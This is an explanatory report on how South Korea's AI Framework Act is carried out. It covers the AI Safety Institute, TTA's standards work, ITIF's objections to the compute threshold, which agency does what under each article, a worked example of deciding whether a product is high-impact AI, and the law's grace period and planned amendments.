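The AI Safety Institute opened inside ETRI in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act. South Korea was a founding member of the international network of such institutes, which also first met in November 2024. Article 12 of the Act later gave the institute a legal basis. Its tasks are to analyse AI risks, develop standards and methods for evaluating safety, and work with other countries.

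In safety evaluation, unlike most certification, the examiner tests the model directly. One item in TTA's guide is whether a developer has prepared defences against attacks on its model. A certifier can check this from the developer's plans, tests and records, while a safety evaluator attacks the model and counts how often the attack works. The evaluator may also look for abilities the developer never intended, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

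Each method can miss what the other finds. A careful company with complete records can still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with a model learns little about whether the company will notice a fault six months later. The ministry's guideline partly combines the two methods. It advises companies that use open-source models to concentrate on attack tests, known as red teaming, because they cannot easily inspect the model's inner workings.

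### ITIF's objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, criticised the Act's approach to standards and testing in September 2025, when the enforcement decree was still a draft. The Act lets the government create technical standards itself, but in ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar argue that industry should write the standards and the government should only bring companies together and support them. Kim and Omaar fear that government standards would lag behind industry practice and win little acceptance abroad.

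TTA's process already comes close to what they want, because companies take part in the project groups and the standards are voluntary. The weak point is that the ministry's funding can still influence which work gets done, even if industry leads the drafting. Lee and Kim's paper on the AI group and Lee Hye-jin's paper on international work both acknowledge money for standardisation projects that the ministry provided through its research-funding bodies.

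ITIF's more serious objection is to how models are chosen for closer oversight. Article 32 puts safety duties on developers whose systems took more than a set amount of computation to train. The draft decree put the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Kim and Omaar argue that computation measures what a developer spent, not what a model can do or how people use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of it, and a little extra training can make an existing model much more powerful. More efficient methods will also make any fixed threshold out of date.

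KT's 32-billion-parameter model is almost certainly exempt from the Article 32 duties, even though companies may use it to deal with large numbers of customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model of this size would reach the threshold only after training on about 520 trillion tokens. The ministry's data plan for 2027 covers about one trillion tokens.

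Kim and Omaar propose dropping the threshold and amending Article 12 so that the AI Safety Institute could test models already in use. The institute would concentrate on high-impact areas, track failures and publish its findings. It would also measure how much energy a model uses and check whether users can understand its answers. This would give the public much better information than a training figure does, because only tests after release can show whether a model that gives good answers in a laboratory does badly in a hospital.

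But tests after release come too late for some dangers. A model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack should be identified before thousands of people have access to it. A computation threshold is crude, but a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, so officials know early which models to watch. South Korea could keep the threshold as an early warning and also authorize the institute to test smaller models that people already use.

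ITIF also wants to replace most of the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable results. Each ministry would set targets for safety, fairness and reliability in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science (KRISS) would design the tests. MSIT's guideline relies instead on written policies, assigned staff and records that companies must keep for five years. Kim and Omaar are right that a company can complete all of this without making its system any safer. But their alternative depends on good tests, and TTA's own staff want the AI group to build up its work on testing.

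### How independent are the testers?

TTA and the AI Safety Institute both have close ties to a ministry that wants Korean AI companies to succeed. When TTA reorganised in 2026 to strengthen its checks on AI safety and reliability, it said the change supported the government's goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, Digital Today reported. TTA also depends on companies to help write the standards it uses to judge products.

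Another problem is that the institute is part of ETRI. If it evaluated ETRI's own language model, Eagle, it would be judging its parent body's work. In its guideline for companies, the ministry says that those who check a model should ideally be separate from those who develop it, and the same advice applies to ETRI.

None of this proves that either body has softened a result. TTA also has a commercial reason to be strict, because a certificate that any product could get would be worth little to exporters. International standards also make TTA's work easier to check than private criteria would, because an outsider can read ISO/IEC 38507 and ask whether Gyeonggi Province meets it.

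Moving work to another public body would solve only part of the problem. ITIF recommends that KRISS design the tests, and KRISS is separate from TTA and ETRI, but the government funds it too. Publishing the results would probably do more. The full scores from the foundation-model contest let outsiders see what had decided it. If TTA and the institute published similar detail, including the tests that a product failed before it passed, buyers and researchers could judge the testers.

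## Who does what under the AI Framework Act?

The AI Framework Act gives its strongest powers to the minister of science and ICT, who can confirm that a product is high-impact AI, investigate companies and order them to correct or suspend what they are doing. The agencies mostly advise, test and administer. The Act or its enforcement decree provides for some of this work, and the ministry has designated NIA to do more of it. The agencies were already doing the rest.

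### Tasks by article

In the table, "statute" means the Act assigns the task or creates the body, and "decree" means the enforcement decree does so. "Designation" means the ministry has named a body to fill a role in the Act. "Practice" means an agency does the work without a known assignment under the Act.

| Article | Task | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Support AI policymaking | NIA, as the AI Policy Center | Designation |
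| 12 | Study AI risks and evaluate safety | AI Safety Institute, inside ETRI | Statute for the institute, practice for its place in ETRI |
| 13 | Support research and safe use | IITP funds research; ETRI and others do it | Practice |
| 14 | Develop standards | TTA | Practice |
| 15 | Provide training data | NIA, through AI Hub | Practice |
| 16 | Confirm AI products for public procurement | KOSA, with TTA | Decree |
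| 30 | Support verification and certification | TTA | Practice |
| 32 | Receive safety results for the largest AI systems | Minister | Statute |
| 33 | Confirm high-impact AI | Minister, with help from NIA | Statute for the minister, designation for NIA |
| 35 | Assess a product's effect on basic rights | The company that offers it | Statute |
| 40 | Investigate companies and order corrections | Minister | Statute |

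*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT's summary of the draft decree, names no agency for Articles 13, 14, 15 and 30. Neither does Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), which describes the final version. IITP, TTA and NIA have a legal basis elsewhere. TTA's designation for national standards, for example, comes from the National Radio Research Agency, not Article 14.

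An amendment to the Act that passed in October 2026 provides a legal basis for requiring government projects to put their AI training data on AI Hub, as Lee Kyung-tae (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. NIA runs AI Hub, but requiring projects to use the site does not by itself make NIA legally responsible for it.

Article 32 applies only to AI systems that exceed a computation threshold, use the most advanced technology and could affect people's basic rights widely and seriously. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and send the results to the minister. Shin & Kim don't mention any role for the AI Safety Institute in examining these results, though it is the obvious body to do so.

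Under Article 35, companies assess their own products. The draft decree listed seven things for an assessment to cover, including which groups the product affects, which of their rights are at risk and how the company would prevent or remedy any harm. Assessment is voluntary, but government bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The ministry also planned to help companies pay for assessments and certification.

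### Article 39 and the decree

The president signed the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. When a ministry entrusts tasks to other bodies, as under Article 39, a decree usually lists the tasks and the bodies that receive them.

The ministry's summary of the draft covers designation, mentioning rules for the AI Policy Center, the AI Safety Institute and an agency to support AI clusters, areas where the government brings AI businesses together. Neither this summary nor Shin & Kim's account names a body that has been entrusted with a task.

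Summaries often leave out procedural clauses, so the ministry may have entrusted tasks that they do not mention. But an agency's usual work is not evidence of entrustment. TTA's certification of AI products, for example, does not show that the ministry has entrusted its Article 30 tasks to TTA. For anyone dealing with TTA, entrustment can determine whether the criminal liability in Article 41 applies.

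### How NIA became the AI Policy Center

NIA worked on the Act for years before having a formal role under it. The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and the ministry assigned NIA to draft it, according to Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Between 2020 and 2023, the ministry also convened four task forces of lawyers, academics and other specialists to support the work. In 2025, the ministry published the draft decree and guidelines on NIA's website for comment.

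Article 11 made it possible to formalise this relationship. The designation came on 29 April 2026, and the centre opened on 30 June at NIA's office in Seoul. At the opening, NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, said NIA was the first and only public institution to receive the role, Han Jeong-ho reported.

The centre is part of NIA and not a new organisation. NIA's AI policy office runs it, with the 59 staff in five teams, and the head of that office, Lee Yong-jin, was expected to lead it, as Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*. It has four functions:

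- **Policy development.** The centre helps the ministry prepare the AI master plan and the plans for carrying it out. It also helps public bodies design AI projects and estimate their cost.
- **Impact analysis.** It measures how AI affects the economy, jobs, industry, safety and social inclusion. It plans to repeat the measurements so that officials can see changes over time, and to survey public opinion.
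- **Trend analysis.** It follows AI policy and technology in South Korea and abroad, and supplies Korean data to international rankings such as Stanford University's AI Index.
- **Legal research.** It helps write the rules and guidelines under the Act, and helps run the system for confirming high-impact AI.

The centre's impact analysis covers AI's effects on society as a whole. It is separate from the Article 35 assessments, in which a company examines how its own product could affect people.

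NIA influences companies most through its legal work. It helps write the guidelines that companies and officials use to decide whether a product is high-impact AI, though it cannot make that decision itself.

### KOSA and public procurement

KOSA, the AI and software industry association, determines what counts as an AI product. This is necessary because Article 16 of the Act requires government bodies to give priority to AI products and services when they make purchases or commission work.

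In May 2026 the ministry proposed that the Korean AI promotion association, a body that Article 26 provides for, confirm that a product uses AI. KOSA fills that role, according to Shin & Kim. TTA's part is to provide the technical review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The ministry can also add products to the list itself by issuing a notice.

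The government approved the revised decree on 14 July, a week before the procurement rules were due to take effect. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) confirms that the final version defines which products qualify, but the details about KOSA and TTA come from the May draft.

KOSA's confirmation covers much less than a TTA certificate of trustworthiness. It establishes that a product contains AI, not that it is safe or works well. This is a weak check, especially since the Act also protects officials who buy AI from liability for losses the purchase causes, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

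The protection has a reasonable purpose, because officials who fear blame may avoid new technology. But it makes careful checks before purchase more important. KOSA represents companies that want to sell to the government, so it has little reason to be strict. TTA's review may stop companies from passing off ordinary software as AI, but the buyer still has to find out whether the product is any good.

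### A worked case: is this high-impact AI?

Suppose a small company sells software that summarizes loan applications for bank staff, who then make the decision. The software counts as high-impact AI only if it is used in an area listed in the definition and could seriously affect people.

CSET's translation of the Act lists ten areas, from drinking water to the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add others by decree. One area covers judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, and the Act gives loan assessments as an example. The software is used in loan assessment, but it is less clear whether a summary counts as a judgment, or how serious its effect is when an employee makes the final decision.

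Under Article 33, the company must first review the product itself before offering it, and may ask the minister for confirmation if necessary. The company might begin with the ministry's support desk, which can explain the guidelines and how they apply to similar products. The desk's advice is not final, because the Act gives the power of confirmation to the minister.

If the company is still unsure, it can send the minister a request with a description of its service. Under the draft decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to reply. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, and must tell the company in writing the reason for the extension and its length.

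Officials consider how customers use the product, which basic rights it could harm, and how severe and frequent the harm could be. The minister makes the decision and can set up an expert committee for advice, while NIA helps run the process. The ministry planned to settle the criteria for each field with the responsible regulator, which for lending would be the Financial Services Commission.

If the minister confirms that the software is high-impact AI, the company must tell its customers so in advance and carry out the duties in Article 34, such as managing risks and arranging human supervision. It must also publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system.

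The penalty depends on which duty a company breaks. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to notify customers. According to Shin & Kim, if a company neglects its Article 34 duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the violation and fines it only if it disobeys. KOSA and NIA have no part in imposing penalties.

The person applying for the loan gets little direct protection. Park points out that most of the Act's duties protect "users", and that the ministry's rules count businesses that deploy AI as users. Here the user would probably be the bank. The applicant has more to lose, but the Act's only measure meant for people in that position is the impact assessment, which the company may choose not to do.

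### The support desk

The ministry set up the desk to help companies during the Act's first period. KOSA hosts the desk's page on its website and runs the desk with NIA. *김형철 NIA 원장, 첫 현장 행보…KOSA 손잡고 AI 정책·법제 강화* (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026) reports that the two bodies reviewed the desk's results in June 2026.

By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries. Of these, 212 were about transparency, which mostly means telling people when they are dealing with AI, and 117 were about whether a product was high-impact AI. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reported these figures in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, along with complaints that the rules were still unclear eight months after the Act took effect.

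One complaint concerns labels on content made by AI. The ministry's guideline lets a company choose between a visible label and an invisible one, such as machine-readable data in the file. But a company that chooses an invisible label must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this removes most of the reason to use an invisible label. A legal specialist told Jo that the duty should fall on the developers of AI models, who can build an invisible label into the output, rather than on companies that only use the models.

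Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, pointed out that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect. Seon wants the criteria in the Act or another binding rule so that companies can predict which effects will count.

The desk's staff can explain a vague criterion but cannot make it precise, so better advice from them would not solve either problem. The ministry said in November 2025 that it would use companies' comments to the desk when revising the Act and the guidelines, and it has since begun work on amendments.

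KOSA's part in the desk is useful because a company may speak more openly to its trade association than to the regulator. But KOSA also has an interest in keeping its members' duties light. If the ministry published the desk's common answers without company names, outsiders could check whether the advice was sound.

### The grace period

Companies' duties have applied since January 2026, but the ministry is enforcing very few of them. It promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027. It also limited its investigations to exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act*.

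The approach drew criticism from both sides before the Act took effect. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) described a dispute between people who thought AI would be "effectively unregulated" and others who feared for Korean companies' competitiveness. Writing for an association of privacy professionals, Kyoungsic Min argued against the draft rules in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The National Human Rights Commission had also objected to proposals to postpone the Act's regulatory provisions.

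Even after the grace period, 30 million won will be trivial for a large company. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also describes the minister's power to order a company to suspend a service. That power is a much greater threat.

Delaying fines is fair while companies cannot tell which rules apply to them. The limit on investigations is harder to defend, because an investigation need not end in a penalty. Without more investigations, the ministry has to rely largely on what companies choose to tell it, and it may reach the end of the grace period without knowing how many comply.

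### The amendments

The National AI Strategy Committee has told the ministry to revise the Act, the decree and the guidelines, in item 34 of its action plan. Park traces many of the Act's problems to its broad category of "AI business operator". European law gives separate duties to companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it, but the Korean Act mostly does not.

The ministry tried to correct this through the decree and guidelines, without changing the Act. In Park's view, the ministry ended up making developers responsible for things their customers control. In the loan case, the software company would have to protect a bank that knows far more about lending and decides how to use the summaries.

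Park has a stake in the argument, having chaired the group whose proposal became a model for Item 34. But the complaints about labels support the same point, because they also concern a duty that may fall on the wrong company.

The ministry formed a study group of about 50 people in late March 2026, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller group began turning the study group's ideas into draft articles. It is also considering AI agents, AI in robots and other machines, and bills already before the National Assembly, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026). One of those bills would divide the labelling duty between developers and the companies that use their models.

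NIA does the staff work for the drafting group, so it is helping to revise a law that it drafted. It knows why the clauses are written as they are, but it may be slow to see their faults. An NIA official told Lee that where the panels disagree sharply, the group may write two or more versions of an article. The ministry planned to consult other government bodies and move ahead with the changes in the last quarter of 2026.
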